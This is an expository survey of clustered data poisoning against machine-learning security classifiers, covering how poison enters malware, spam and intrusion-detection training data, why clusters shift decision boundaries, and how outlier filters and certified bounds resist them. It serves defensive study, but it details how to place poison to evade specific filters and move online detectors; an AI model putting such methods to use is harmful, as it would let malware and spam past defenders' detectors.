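# Clustered data poisoning of machine-learning security classifiers

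## How poisoned data reaches a security classifier

Data poisoning is an attack in which someone adds or alters training data so that the trained model makes the errors the attacker wants. In clustered poisoning, the added examples closely resemble one another, at least in the properties that matter to the model, and together they change how it classifies anything similar. Security classifiers, which sort files, messages or network traffic into malicious and benign, are exposed to this attack because they need a steady supply of new examples, and much of that supply comes from strangers. Poisoning attacks predate today's large neural networks. The earliest ones in computer security targeted spam detectors and programs that generated signatures for computer worms, according to *Poisoning Network Flow Classifiers* (Severi, Boboila and colleagues, 2023).

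### From an uploaded file to a working detector

Anyone can upload a Windows program to VirusTotal, a website that scans files with many antivirus products at once. According to VirusTotal's *How it works*, the site uses over 70 scanners and shares the results with its scanning partners, who use them to improve their own products, while premium customers may receive the file itself. *A Deep Dive into VirusTotal* (2022) analysed 328 million reports on 235 million files from one year of the service's feed.

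The file now needs a label, and VirusTotal does not supply one. A report might state that 34 of 72 engines flagged the file. Whoever builds a training set has to turn that count into a verdict by choosing a threshold, as *MH-1M* (2025), which describes a large dataset of Android apps, points out. *MH-1M* recommends four detections. Anderson and Roth (2018) required more than 40 for *EMBER*, an earlier dataset of Windows files. A file with ten detections would be labeled malicious under the first threshold but not the second.

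For *EMBER2024*, Joyce, Zak and colleagues (2025) listed files new to VirusTotal every day for 64 weeks and queried each one again at least 90 days later. They labelled a file benign if no product detected it in a scan at least 30 days after submission, and malicious if five or more products with no known business or data-sharing ties did. They discarded everything in between. The team collected 6,315 files that no product had flagged at first but that were later labelled malicious. A dataset built from first-day verdicts under the same rule would have labelled all of them benign, and a model trained on it would have learned from those wrong labels.

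Joyce and colleagues also removed near-duplicate files, using a fingerprint that changes little when a file changes little. But they compared each file only with others already chosen from the same week. Each remaining file became a labeled row of 2,568 numbers.

A security company does much the same at larger scale. *Explanation-Guided Backdoor Poisoning Attacks Against Malware Classifiers* (Severi, Meyer and colleagues, 2020) describes vendors that buy labelled files from such platforms and sometimes add a small set of files they have vetted themselves. The vendors then extract features, train a model and ship it to customers' machines. They need tens to hundreds of millions of labelled files, which makes careful screening very expensive.

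An outsider can act at the start of this chain by contributing a file, and at the end by sending the finished detector malware that it has learned to let through. The 2020 study treats the label as something the attacker can't influence, because several independent detection engines determine it. However, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *Weaponizing Ground Truth* that outsiders can influence antivirus-derived labels too. Feature extraction and training happen inside the company.

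Reports in VirusTotal's file feed include a ciphered submitter identifier, which VirusTotal promotes as a way to connect one actor's uploads over time. EMBER2024's records contain hashes, dates, detection ratios and features but no submitter identifier, so anyone who trains on the published dataset alone has to look for signs of poisoning in those fields.

### Spam reports and captured traffic

Spam filters get their labels from users. Google (2007) told Gmail users that their "Report Spam" and "Not Spam" clicks shaped their personal filter and also helped the wider community, and *Understanding Gmail's spam filters* (Kumaran, 2022) still described user feedback as key to the filtering. The sender of a message therefore controls its content but usually not its label.

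How far that protects the filter depends on who its users are. Huang, Joseph and colleagues (2011), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, studied SpamBayes, an open-source filter meant for individuals and small organisations. They thought it implausible that such users would mislabel their own mail on purpose, and hard to trick them into approving spam. It seemed much easier to trick them into marking an odd but legitimate-looking message as spam, so the team based its attacks on that. On public web mail, attackers can also open accounts and label messages themselves. Bursztein (2018), in *Attacks against machine learning*, reports that spammer groups did this to Gmail by reporting spam as "not spam" in bulk.

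An intrusion detector learns from recorded traffic. In the setting that Severi and colleagues studied in 2023, a monitoring tool called Zeek condenses captured packets into a log. Each line describes one connection, giving its addresses, ports, duration, bytes and packets sent, and how it ended. A second step groups the lines by internal machine, destination port and 30-second window, then computes counts, sums, minima and maxima for each group to produce one training point. An attacker with a foothold on the network can add connections, which raises some of the sums, but cannot remove or rewrite other people's connections.

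Some network detectors use no labels. Huang and colleagues examined one that learned normal traffic patterns on a backbone network and retrained each week on the previous week's traffic. It learned any extra traffic as normal unless the previous week's model had flagged it.

### Points, boundaries and loss

Suppose a malware detector measures only two features of a file: how random its bytes look ($x_1$) and how many system functions it calls ($x_2$), both scaled so that zero is average. Each file is then a point on a plane, called the feature space. Suppose also that malware tends to fall towards the lower right, with random-looking bytes and few system functions, and ordinary software towards the upper left. A simple classifier separates the two groups with a straight line, called the decision boundary, where its verdict changes. The geometry is the same with 2,568 features, although it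 can't be drawn.

Training means choosing the line. Write $y=+1$ for a file labelled malicious and $y=-1$ for one labelled benign, and let $\theta$ stand for the weights that the classifier puts on the features. Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, use this training loss for a support vector machine, a standard linear classifier:

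$$L(\theta; D) = \frac{\lambda}{2}\|\theta\|^2 + \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(x,y)\in D} \max(0,\; 1 - y\,\theta^\top x)$$

The sum adds a penalty for every training point that lies on the wrong side of the line, or on the right side but too close to it. The term in front penalises large weights, and $\lambda$ sets how heavily. Training searches for the $\theta$ that minimises the total.

Suppose a linear classifier has weights $\theta=(2,-1)$. A file at $(1,\,0.5)$ scores $2\times1-0.5=1.5$, so the classifier labels it malicious. The file's loss is zero if its training label is also malicious, but $1+1.5=2.5$ if that label is benign. Among 1,000 clean points, 30 copies of this point labeled benign contribute $75/1030$, or about 0.07, to the average loss. Training can reduce that contribution by rotating the decision boundary until the copies fall on the benign side, and any real malware near them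 is then classified as benign too.

A poisoning rate, the number of poisoned points as a share of the training data, is ambiguous unless its denominator is stated. Those 30 points are 3% of the clean set and 2.9% of the combined set. The difference is trivial here, but poison equal to half the clean set is only a third of the combined set. Koh and colleagues use the clean set as the denominator.

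### What an attack aims at

Huang and colleagues classify attacks by what the attacker influences, what harm results and how narrow the target is. They introduced this classification in earlier work, and researchers still use its distinctions, though the terms have changed.

A causative attack influences the training data, and data poisoning is the standard example. In the two-feature picture, poisoning moves the line. An exploratory attack targets the finished model without affecting its training. Evasion is an exploratory attack in which a malware author changes a sample at test time until its point crosses the existing line and the detector lets it through.

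An attack can harm integrity, by letting malicious items through, or availability, by causing so many mistakes that people stop using the classifier. Huang and colleagues also list privacy attacks, which extract information from the model. The attacker's goal can range from misclassifying one chosen email to causing errors of any kind. Koh and colleagues study the broad case, called an indiscriminate attack, in which the attacker wants to raise the average error on ordinary test data.

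*Machine Learning Security against Data Poisoning* (Cina, Grosse and colleagues, 2024) compares three kinds of poisoning attack on a single two-class drawing. An indiscriminate attack tilts the whole decision boundary. A targeted attack leaves the boundary mostly unchanged but adds a small bulge that takes in one particular sample. A backdoor attack trains the model to give the attacker's chosen verdict on any sample that contains a planted pattern, called a trigger. The attacker must therefore both poison the training data and put the trigger in the sample at test time.

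These aims call for different measurements. Overall test error measures general degradation but can stay normal after a targeted or backdoor attack. Those attacks are better measured by the attack success rate, the share of the attacker's chosen test samples that the poisoned model misclassifies as intended. A company that checks only overall accuracy before release could ship a backdoored detector without noticing.

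Attacks also differ in whether the poisoned points are labeled correctly. Label-flipped poison has the wrong label, like the 30 points above. In a clean-label attack, the labels are correct, but the model learns a misleading pattern from the features. For example, a harmless program with an unusual combination of header values might enter the training set, correctly labeled as benign. The model learns to associate that combination with benign software, which makes it more likely to classify malware with the same header values as benign. Severi and colleagues used clean-label attacks in both their malware and traffic studies because they assumed that the attacker could not control the labels.

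### How poisoned points come to lie together

A poisoned cluster is a group of poisoned points that lie close together, either in the full feature space or in a few important features. The simplest way to create one is to repeat a point. Koh and colleagues concentrate their poison in a few distinct locations, partly because this makes the attack easier to compute and partly because it defeats the type of outlier filter that removes training points far from their nearest neighbours. A repeated point passes this filter because its nearest neighbours are its own copies. Repetition is easy in email, where one message can be sent a thousand times. In malware collections that identify files by hash, exact copies may count only once, but different files can still produce the same feature values.

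Slightly modified copies of one sample form a looser cluster. Each file has its own hash, but the measured properties differ little, so the points lie close together. Yang and colleagues used such variants because a single poisoned sample may be too weak to influence a model. The near-duplicate check in EMBER2024 would catch some of these groups, if the files arrived in the same week and their fingerprints were close enough.

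The hardest cluster to detect consists of different samples that share a trigger. A calculator, a printer driver and a game still have little in common after an attacker gives all three the same few header values. If the trigger fixes 8 of the 2,568 features and, for simplicity, two unrelated files differ by one unit in every feature, adding the trigger to both reduces their squared distance only from 2,568 to 2,560. Measuring distance over all features therefore barely reveals the cluster, even though the poisoned files have identical values for the 8 trigger features.

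The model responds to that small dense patch. In the intuitive account that Severi and colleagues gave in 2020, the trigger creates a dense area within its own subspace, and the boundary shifts to accommodate it if there is enough poison, if few clean points lie nearby or if the model was already unsure there. The subspace can be tiny. *Analyzing and Mitigating Poisoning Attacks on Flow-Based Intrusion Detection* (2026) tested triggers in a single traffic feature, such as flow duration, and in a pair of timing features. The choice of feature mattered a good deal. A trigger in packets per second, for instance, needed much more poison to work.

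### What the attacker knows and controls

A poisoning experiment is hard to interpret without knowing what it assumes about the attacker. Huang and colleagues distinguish between an attacker's knowledge of the learning algorithm, the feature space and the data. They advise designers to assume, as cryptographers do, that the algorithm is public, but consider it more reasonable to treat the data as at least partly secret.

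They distinguish two models of the attacker's control over the data. In the insertion model, which fits spam, the attacker can add a limited number of points with any content. In the alteration model, which fits traffic volumes, the attacker can change many points, but each only by a limited amount. The feature space also limits the attacker. In SpamBayes, an attacker can only include or omit a given word, but one email can contain thousands of words. The backbone detector had just 54 features, one per network link, but extra traffic could greatly increase any of them.

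| Study | What the attacker knows | What the attacker can do | Who sets the labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues, SpamBayes | Algorithm and features; from the victim's language up to parts of a target email | Send whole messages | The user |
| Koh and colleagues, linear classifiers | Clean training data, test data and training procedure | Add points up to a fixed share of the clean set | The attacker |
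| Severi and colleagues, malware | Varies from full knowledge to limited data or limited knowledge of the model | Add benign files with altered features | Antivirus products |
| Severi and colleagues, network traffic | A small sample of similar data; answers to queries | Insert connections | The defender's process |

Koh and colleagues acknowledge that a real attacker might not have all the information they assume. They assume it because a defence should hold even against an attacker who does, so their results are best read as a worst case. Attackers can also partly make up for limited knowledge. Cina and colleagues describe attackers who gather similar data, train a substitute model, design the poison against that model and rely on it working on the real target. The strongest opponent for any defence is the adaptive attacker, who knows the defence and designs the poison to get past it.

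### Three datasets

Much of the experimental evidence comes from a few public collections. The Enron spam dataset combines spam with real email from employees of the energy company Enron. EMBER, from Anderson and Roth, holds features of 1.1 million Windows files. Its 900,000 training files are split equally among malicious, benign and unlabelled. Anderson and Roth call the dataset relatively "easy" because every labelled file was flagged either by no antivirus vendor or by more than 40. CTU-13 consists of thirteen recordings of network traffic from the Czech Technical University in Prague, in which ordinary traffic is mixed with traffic from botnets (networks of hijacked computers under common control).

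## Theory: why a cluster of training points moves a decision boundary

How far a poisoned cluster moves a decision boundary depends largely on the kind of classifier. Some classifiers fit one rule to the whole feature space, so every training point affects every classification at least slightly. Others classify each file mainly by the training points near it. Clustered poison works against both kinds, but the effort required of the attacker and how far the damage spreads differ.

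### A boundary midway between two means

A simple malware detector might use a single feature and set its decision boundary halfway between that feature's mean over the benign training files and its mean over the malicious ones. If 1,000 benign files average 0 and 1,000 malicious files average 4, the boundary is at 2, and the detector classifies any file with a value above 2 as malware.

An attacker now adds 30 files at 6, all labelled benign. The benign mean becomes

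$$\frac{1000\times 0+30\times 6}{1030}\approx 0.175$$

and the boundary moves to $(0.175+4)/2$, or about 2.09. Malware between 2 and 2.09 now gets through. The poisoned files themselves would not, since 6 is still far above the boundary. The damage falls on files that look nothing like the poison.

The 30 files affect the result only through their sum, which is 180. Fifteen files at 3 and fifteen at 9 would move the boundary by the same amount. An attacker can therefore put all the poison in one place without reducing its effect.

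Poisoned files have less effect in a larger dataset. With 10,000 clean files in each class, the same 30 poisoned files would move the boundary by less than 0.01. In the original dataset, moving the boundary from 2 to 3 takes 500 poisoned files at 6, half the number of genuine benign files. An attacker who can place files further out needs far fewer of them. For example, 30 files at 60 would move the boundary to about 2.87.

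The harm also depends on how many files lie near the boundary. If the malicious files follow a bell curve around 4 with a standard deviation of 2, moving the boundary from 2 to 2.09 raises the share of missed malware from about 16% to 17%. If the standard deviation is 0.5, the detector misses fewer than one malicious file in 10,000 with either boundary.

Suya, Zhang and colleagues (2023) proved in *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* that a linear classifier can resist indiscriminate poisoning without any defence if the classes are far apart, each class varies little and the region where the attacker may place points is small. They also ran four leading attacks on undefended linear support vector machines, with poison equal to 3% of the clean set. The strongest attack raised the test error by less than 4 percentage points on some pairs of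 handwritten digits and by more than 30 on the Enron spam data. The four attacks mostly performed alike on any one dataset, so the difference in error depended more on the data than on the choice of attack.

### Two locations are enough for a linear classifier

Koh and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, clustering the poisoned points also doesn't weaken an attack on a support vector machine, even though these models don't use class means. Suppose the defender discards every training point outside a fixed permitted region, then trains a two-class support vector machine or a logistic regression model (a linear classifier with a smoother penalty for errors). Suppose also that the permitted region for each class is convex, meaning that it contains the straight line between any two of its points. If some set of poisoned points makes the defender learn the weights $\hat\theta$, then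 another set, no larger, produces exactly the same $\hat\theta$ with at most two distinct points, one for each class.

The proof starts from the fact that training ends at the minimum of the loss, where the gradient (the slope with respect to the weights) is zero:

$$\lambda\hat\theta+\sum_{\text{clean}}\nabla\ell(\hat\theta;x,y)+\sum_{\text{poison}}\nabla\ell(\hat\theta;x,y)=0$$

Here $\ell$ is the loss on a single point. The poison appears only in the last sum. The regularised loss is strictly convex, so it has only one minimum, and any other poison with the same gradient sum gives the defender the same weights.

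One location per class can supply that sum. In a support vector machine, a training point incurs a loss and contributes the gradient $-yx$ only if it is on the wrong side of the boundary or too close to it. Poisoned points labelled benign have $y=-1$, so those that incur a loss contribute the sum of their feature vectors. The attacker can replace them with the same number of copies of their average without changing this sum. The average lies in the permitted region because the region is convex. It also incurs a loss, because the points that incur one all lie on the same side of a straight line, and so does their average.

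For example, let the poisoned model have weights $\hat\theta=(2,-1)$, and let three files labelled benign lie at $(1,1)$, $(2,0)$ and $(3,2)$. Their gradients add up to $(6,3)$, and so do the gradients of three copies of $(2,1)$. The total loss is also the same, 12, because the original files have losses of 2, 5 and 5 and each copy has a loss of 4.

A point exactly at the margin can have any weight between 0 and 1, so the total weight, and therefore the number of copies, may be fractional. In logistic regression, every point has its own weight, which depends on how badly the model fits it. The single replacement point is then a weighted average of the original points, and Koh and colleagues show that its total weight never exceeds the original number of points. A real dataset can hold only whole copies, so the attacker has to round, which should change little when there are hundreds of copies.

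The general argument uses the Carathéodory number of a set, a quantity from geometry. It is the smallest number of points from the set that is always enough to form any weighted average of the set's members. A set made of two convex pieces has a Carathéodory number of at most two. With two classes, the possible gradients form one convex piece per class, so two distinct points are enough. With more classes, the gradient of a point in a support vector machine depends on both its label and the wrong class that the model scores highest. That gives $k(k-1)$ pieces for $k$ classes, so $k(k-1)$ distinct points are enough. An attack on a classifier that sorts malware into ten families would need at most 90 distinct points.

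The theorem limits the number of locations but not the total amount of poison. An attack that used 300 points may still need 300, split between two locations, but the attacker has to search for only two good positions instead of hundreds. With 3% poison, Koh and colleagues' attacks raised a spam filter's test error from 3% to 24%.

The proof's conditions are strict. Outlier filters usually take their thresholds from the combined clean and poisoned data, so moving the poison into two piles also changes the permitted region. Koh and colleagues acknowledge this and argue that the region tends to shift in the attacker's favour, which is plausible but isn't part of the proof. The permitted region may also not be convex. The average of two emails may have a word count of one half, and the average of two programs' feature vectors may not match any possible program. For word counts, Koh and colleagues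 round the values at random, which spreads the pile out somewhat. The proof also needs a loss with a single minimum, which most neural networks lack.

### When nearby points decide

In *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks*, Jagielski, Severi and colleagues (2020) studied an attacker who wants a model to misclassify one group of similar points and behave normally on all others. They proved that, under some assumptions, models that decide locally cannot resist this attack. One example is the nearest-neighbour classifier, which labels a point from the training points closest to it.

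The proof is simple in the extreme case, where a model treats each subgroup separately and gives all its points the same label. *Fragile Giants* (2024) explains that such a model makes the fewest training errors by giving every subgroup its majority label. If an attacker flips the labels of more than half the points in a subgroup, the model's label for the whole subgroup changes. Any method that minimises training errors will give this result, because the wrong labels are now in the majority.

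Most local models use a softer vote. *Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective* (2023) uses one called kernel smoothing to test a theory of backdoor attacks on simulated data:

$$\hat f(x)=\frac{\sum_i y_i\,k(x,x_i)}{\sum_i k(x,x_i)}$$

The kernel $k$ measures how similar two points are, so each training point votes with its label and nearby points get more weight. Kernel ridge regression works in a similar way but also penalises complicated fits. Its score is

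$$f(x)=\sum_i \alpha_i\,k(x,x_i),\qquad \alpha=(K+cI)^{-1}y$$

where $K$ is the table of similarities between all pairs of training points and $I$ is the identity matrix. The constant $c$ is the number of training points times a ridge parameter $\lambda$, which sets the strength of the penalty. A positive score means malicious and a negative score means benign.

Suppose a small spot in feature space contains $N$ clean files labelled benign ($-1$) and $m$ poisoned files labelled malicious ($+1$). The attacker here wants the detector to block legitimate software. Swapping the labels gives the case where the attacker wants to protect malware, and the arithmetic is the same. For simplicity, assume the kernel is 1 between any two points in the spot and 0 between a point in the spot and any point outside it.

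Let $A$ be the sum of the coefficients $\alpha_i$ in the spot. Since every kernel value there is 1, $A$ is also the score of any new file that lands there. For each training point in the spot, the equation for $\alpha$ becomes

$$A+c\,\alpha_i=y_i$$

Adding this up over all $N+m$ points gives $(N+m)A+cA=m-N$, and therefore

$$f=A=\frac{m-N}{c+N+m}$$

The denominator is always positive, so the verdict depends only on whether $m$ exceeds $N$. Changing the verdict takes 11 poisoned files if the spot contains 10 clean files, and 191 if it contains 190. Kernel smoothing gives the same formula without the $c$, so the threshold is the same.

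| Clean files in the spot ($N$) | Poisoned files ($m$) | Score if $c=10$ | Score if $c=1{,}000$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | −0.50 | −0.010 |
| 10 | 11 | 0.03 | 0.001 |
| 10 | 40 | 0.50 | 0.03 |
| 190 | 11 | −0.85 | −0.15 |
| 190 | 191 | 0.003 | 0.0007 |

A larger $c$ shrinks every score towards zero but changes no verdict. The size of $c$ matters if the defender acts only on confident scores. To reach a score of 0.5, the attacker needs $m=c+3N$ poisoned files. With 10 clean files, that is 40 poisoned files when $c$ is 10 and 1,030 when $c$ is 1,000.

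### A cluster with no clean neighbours

An attacker can avoid the local vote by choosing a spot with no clean files. Setting $N=0$ in the formula gives a score of $m/(c+m)$, so even one poisoned point is a majority. This is a special case of a law that Granziol (2026), in *Safety-Efficacy Trade Off*, derived for mislabelled clusters in kernel ridge regression. His version lets the test point $x_0$ lie at some distance from the cluster:

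$$\Delta f(x_0)=k_0\,y_t\,\frac{m}{c+k_\zeta m}$$

Here $\Delta f$ is the change in score, $y_t$ is the label on the poison, $k_0$ is the similarity between the test point and the cluster, and $k_\zeta$ is the similarity of the cluster's points to one another. When $k_0$, $k_\zeta$ and $y_t$ are all 1, $\Delta f$ is $m/(c+m)$.

While $m$ is much smaller than $c/k_\zeta$, the effect grows in proportion to the number of poisoned points. It then levels off at $k_0y_t/k_\zeta$. With $c=100$ and all similarities equal to 1, one poisoned point raises the score by 0.01, ten by 0.09, 100 by 0.50 and 1,000 by 0.91. The last 900 points add less than the first 100, so an attacker gains little by adding more copies once $m$ is several times $c$.

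Granziol assumes that the cluster is tight and that the poison dominates the change at the test point. In the small model above, the second assumption means ignoring the clean neighbours, which can matter a lot. With $c=100$, ten poisoned points in a spot with 190 clean ones raise the score by 0.055, compared with 0.09 if the clean ones are ignored, and leave it at −0.60.

The tightness assumption looks doubtful for a trigger because files that share one may have little else in common. Granziol offers some evidence that a neural network places such samples close together in the features it learns. He trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten classes, with a poison fraction of 1%. In the network's last layer of features, the average clean image from each of the nine other classes lay 5.1 to 6.2 units from the centre of the attacker's target class. With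 the trigger added, the distance fell to between 1.1 and 1.8. This supports the assumption for one kind of image network but does not show whether malware features behave the same way. He also derived how sharply the score changes around a cluster, which matters for detection.

Flexible classifiers in general favour empty regions for the same reason. *Density-aware Sample-specific Attack* (2026) considers a classifier that fits the poisoned data as well as any classifier could. Let $\rho$ be the poisoning rate as a share of the combined set. Where all the clean data carry the opposite label, the poison wins at a point $x$ if

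$$\rho\,p_{\text{poison}}(x)>(1-\rho)\,p_{\text{clean}}(x)$$

where each $p$ is the density of that kind of data at $x$. At a poisoning rate of 1%, the poison has to be more than 99 times as concentrated at $x$ as the clean data. That is hard to achieve in the middle of ordinary software and easy where hardly any clean file lies.

### How far the damage spreads and what sets the price

In the midpoint example, 30 files at 6 changed the verdict on files near 2. The single boundary applies to every file, so the poison shifts it for all of them. In a local model the damage stays near the cluster. Granziol's formula shows how quickly it fades with a common bell-shaped kernel:

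$$k(x,x')=\exp\!\left(-\frac{\|x-x'\|^2}{2\ell^2}\right)$$

The length scale $\ell$ sets how far one point's influence reaches. The cluster's effect on a test file is about 61% of its full strength at distance $\ell$, 14% at $2\ell$, and 1% at $3\ell$.

Moving the midpoint boundary a given distance takes a number of poisoned points proportional to the size of the whole benign training set, whereas flipping the local model's prediction at a spot takes one more point than the clean points already there, however large the rest of the dataset is. Eleven poisoned points flip a spot with ten clean files whether the clean set has 10,000 files, where they equal 0.11% of it, or a million, where they equal 0.0011%. A low overall poisoning rate is therefore weak evidence that the classifier is safe on rare kinds of file.

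Collecting more data helps only if some of it lands in the spot the attacker is targeting. If that spot contains a fixed share of all files, its number of clean files grows with the dataset, and so does the number of poisoned points the attacker needs. This fits the Lethal Dose Conjecture, an unproven claim about targeted poisoning that Suya and colleagues summarise. According to the conjecture, the number of poisoned points a model can tolerate is roughly the size of the dataset divided by the number of clean examples the most efficient learner would need to classify the target correctly. If one file in 1,000 falls in the spot, a learner needs about 1,000 examples to see one of them, so a model trained on a million files should tolerate on the order of 1,000 poisoned points. The local vote gives the same answer, because the spot then contains about 1,000 clean files. Suya and colleagues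 caution that the number of clean examples needed is usually unknown.

Real classifiers can be partly global and partly local. *Model-Targeted Poisoning Attacks with Provable Convergence* (2020) tested label flips on small clusters of similar points, using linear support vector machines and logistic regression. Random flipping did nearly as well as an optimised attack, apparently because small groups have some locality even in a linear model. This advantage faded as the group grew, and flipping was much less effective when the target was the whole population. When a cluster has feature values that few other files share, training can change a linear model's weights on those features with little effect on how it classifies most other files.

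The damage can also stay local in neural networks. Jagielski and colleagues added 126 poisoned points and raised the error on one subpopulation of CIFAR-10 to 74%, while accuracy on the remaining images stayed close to a clean model's.

### Detectors that keep retraining

So far the defender has trained only once. If a detector keeps updating itself on incoming traffic, an attacker can shift it in many small steps, because each accepted point changes what the detector will accept next. In *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, Kloft and Laskov (2010) worked out how far an attacker can shift a simple detector that learns without labels. The detector averages $n$ training points to find a centre, accepts anything within a radius $r$ and flags the rest. The attacker knows the centre and wants the detector to accept a malicious request that lies outside the sphere.

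The attacker's best strategy is to send points that lie just inside the edge of the sphere, in the direction of the malicious request. The detector accepts each point and moves its centre slightly that way, and the attacker places the next point at the new edge. Kloft and Laskov measure progress by the displacement $D$, the distance the centre has moved towards the malicious request, in units of the radius $r$. The detector accepts a request six radii from the original centre once $D$ reaches 5.

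Suppose at first that only the attacker's points arrive. If the detector keeps all its data, each new point counts for less than the last, and after $i$ poisoned points

$$D_i\le\ln\!\left(1+\frac{i}{n}\right)$$

The number of poisoned points an attacker needs therefore grows exponentially with the displacement. For a detector that started with 1,000 points, a displacement of 5 takes at least 147,000 poisoned points. Nelson and Joseph found this reassuring result in 2006, and Kloft and Laskov gave another proof.

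But a detector that never forgets adapts more and more slowly to real changes in traffic. If it holds the weight of its training data fixed at $n$ points, every poisoned point moves the centre by the same amount, $r/n$, and

$$D_i=\frac{i}{n}$$

Now 5,000 poisoned points are enough. This formula applies when the detector makes room for each new point by subtracting the current average, and it holds on average when the detector drops a random old point. Kloft and Laskov also tried dropping the old point nearest to the new one, which should preserve variety in the training data. The attack's progress was still linear, and on recorded web requests, with 250 training points and 20 kinds of exploit, it was about half as fast as the formula for the fixed window predicts.

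Legitimate traffic changes the outcome. Suppose that a share $\nu$ of the incoming points comes from the attacker and that the detector accepts all the legitimate ones. Each new point then changes the expected displacement by

$$\frac{\nu-(1-\nu)\,E(D_i)}{n}$$

The attacker's push, $\nu/n$, stays the same at every step. The pull of legitimate traffic back towards the original centre grows with the displacement. The two balance at

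$$E(D)=\frac{\nu}{1-\nu}$$

and the expected displacement never exceeds this value, however long the attack lasts. An attacker with 5% of the traffic can move the centre by only about 0.053 radii on average. To reach a displacement of 1, the attacker needs half the traffic, and to reach 5, five-sixths of it. As the centre settles, so does the best place for the next poisoned point, and the poison piles up just beyond the original edge.

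The assumption that the detector accepts all legitimate traffic is generous to the defender. As the centre moves, some legitimate points fall outside the sphere on the far side. The detector rejects them, their pull disappears and the attacker can move faster. Kloft and Laskov therefore add a safeguard. If the share of legitimate traffic that the detector rejects exceeds a limit $\alpha$, the operator restores a safe earlier version and temporarily stops the updates. The bound becomes

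$$E(D)\le\frac{\nu+\alpha(1-\nu)}{(1-\nu)(1-\alpha)}$$

If the attacker controls 5% of the traffic and there is a 1% limit on false alarms, this comes to about 0.063 radii, only slightly more than before. The guarantee depends on the operator having a clean version to restore and being able to tell false alarms from real ones. It also depends on the attacker's share of the traffic staying small, and an attacker who can flood a quiet network may be able to raise that share.

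## Theory: when a poisoned cluster can be detected

Kloft and Laskov's detector accepts any point within a fixed radius of its centre. Defenders can screen training data similarly, by scoring how unusual each point looks and discarding the highest-scoring points before training the classifier. Such an outlier filter stops a poisoned cluster only if the cluster looks unusual by the filter's measure. Clustering the poison makes it look ordinary by some measures but barely changes its score on others.

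### Five outlier filters

Koh and colleagues studied five filters. Each scores a training point $x$ with label $y$ and discards the point if the score exceeds a threshold.

| Filter | Score |
|---|---|
| Class mean | $\lVert x-\mu_y\rVert$ |
| Slab | $\lvert (x-\mu_y)^\top(\mu_y-\mu_{-y})\rvert$ |
| Training loss | $\ell(\hat\theta;x,y)$ |
| Subspace | $\lVert x-VV^\top x\rVert$ |
| Neighbour | distance from $x$ to its $k$-th nearest training point |

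Here $\mu_y$ is the mean of the point's own class, $\mu_{-y}$ is the mean of the other class, and $\hat\theta$ is a model trained on the unfiltered data. The columns of $V$ are the few directions that capture most of the variation in the data, so the subspace score is the length of the part that those directions don't capture.

Suppose the mean of the benign files is at $(0,0)$ and the mean of the malicious files is at $(4,0)$. A poisoned file labelled benign at $(3,4)$ is 5 units from the benign mean, but only 3 units from it along the line that joins the two means. The slab filter multiplies this 3 by the distance between the means, which gives a score of 12. A file at $(0,5)$ is also 5 units from the benign mean, but its slab score is zero.

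The slab filter is useful when there are many features. With 2,568 independent features, each with a standard deviation of 1, a typical file lies about 50.7 units from its class mean. Moving it 5 units towards the other class raises that distance to only about 50.9, too small a change for the class-mean filter to catch. The slab filter measures distance only along the line between the class means, where the same 5 units are five standard deviations.

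Stacking the poison in one place barely changes either of these scores. If a class has $n$ clean files and the attacker adds $m$ copies of a point at distance $d$ from their mean, the mean moves towards the copies, which end up at distance $dn/(n+m)$ from it. Thirty copies at distance 6 in a class of 1,000 end up 5.8 units from the new mean, while a single poisoned file would be 6.0 units away. Koh and colleagues therefore keep the poison inside both thresholds while they search for its best position, rather than relying on concentration to get past the two filters.

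The neighbour filter is the easiest to beat because copies of a point count as its neighbours, so six copies are enough if $k$ is 5.

The loss filter discards the points that a model trained on all the data, poison included, fits worst. The local model from the previous section shows why concentration weakens it. Suppose $m$ poisoned points labelled malicious ($+1$) share a spot with no clean files, and $c=100$. The score there is $m/(100+m)$. With squared loss, which is half the squared gap between score and label, each poisoned point has a loss of

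$$\frac12\left(\frac{100}{100+m}\right)^2$$

The loss is 0.49 for a single point, 0.125 for each point in a pile of 100, and 0.004 for each point in a pile of 1,000. If the attacker instead put each of the 1,000 points in its own empty spot, each would have a loss of 0.49.

The loss filter can even remove clean files before poison. This happens when the spot also contains clean files labelled benign and the poison outnumbers them. The score there is then positive, so the clean files have the higher loss. A linear model's boundary can't curve around such a cluster, but a large enough cluster still shifts the boundary towards a position that fits it.

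The subspace filter keeps the directions with the largest sums of squares. Suppose the weakest direction it keeps has a sum of 1,000 over the clean files, and the attacker places copies of a point 6 units out in a direction that no clean file uses. Each copy adds 36 to that direction's sum, so 28 copies bring it to 1,008, enough to displace the weakest direction. The copies' score then drops from 6 to zero. If the 28 points were instead in 28 different unused directions, each direction's sum would be only 36, and every point would keep its score of 6.

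The effect of clustering on the loss and subspace filters therefore depends on the size of the cluster, and a small cluster can still stand out. Both filters caught the poison when Koh and colleagues did not concentrate it.

### A ceiling on the damage

A filter that misses some poison may still be useful if that poison can't do much harm. *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks* (Steinhardt, Koh and Liang, 2017) derives an approximate upper bound on the damage any indiscriminate attack can do when the defender filters the data and then trains a classifier with a convex loss, such as a support vector machine.

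Let $F$ be the region that the filter permits, $n$ the number of clean points and $\epsilon$ the poisoning rate as a share of the clean set. For any model $\theta$, define

$$U(\theta)=\frac1n\sum_{\text{clean}}\ell(\theta;x,y)+\epsilon\max_{(x,y)\in F}\ell(\theta;x,y)$$

The attacker adds $\epsilon n$ points, and the loss of $\theta$ on each is at most its largest loss on any point in $F$. The total loss of $\theta$ on all the data, divided by $n$, is therefore at most $U(\theta)$. Training picks the model with the lowest total loss, so the trained model's total loss divided by $n$ is also at most $U(\theta)$. Losses are never negative, so the same bound applies to its loss on the clean data alone, divided by $n$. This holds for every $\theta$, so the defender can minimize $U$ over $\theta$ and use the minimum as the upper bound on the trained model's clean loss.

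For example, suppose a model has an average loss of 0.03 on the clean data and a loss of at most 0.2 on any point the filter permits. With 30% poison, the ceiling is $0.03+0.3\times0.2=0.09$. A support vector machine's loss is at least 1 on every file it misclassifies, so the error rate can't exceed 9%. If the filter permitted a point with a loss of 10, the ceiling would be 3.03, which is too high to limit the error rate.

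Applying this to new files requires assuming that the clean training loss is close to the test loss and that the filter does not discard clean points that matter much to the model.

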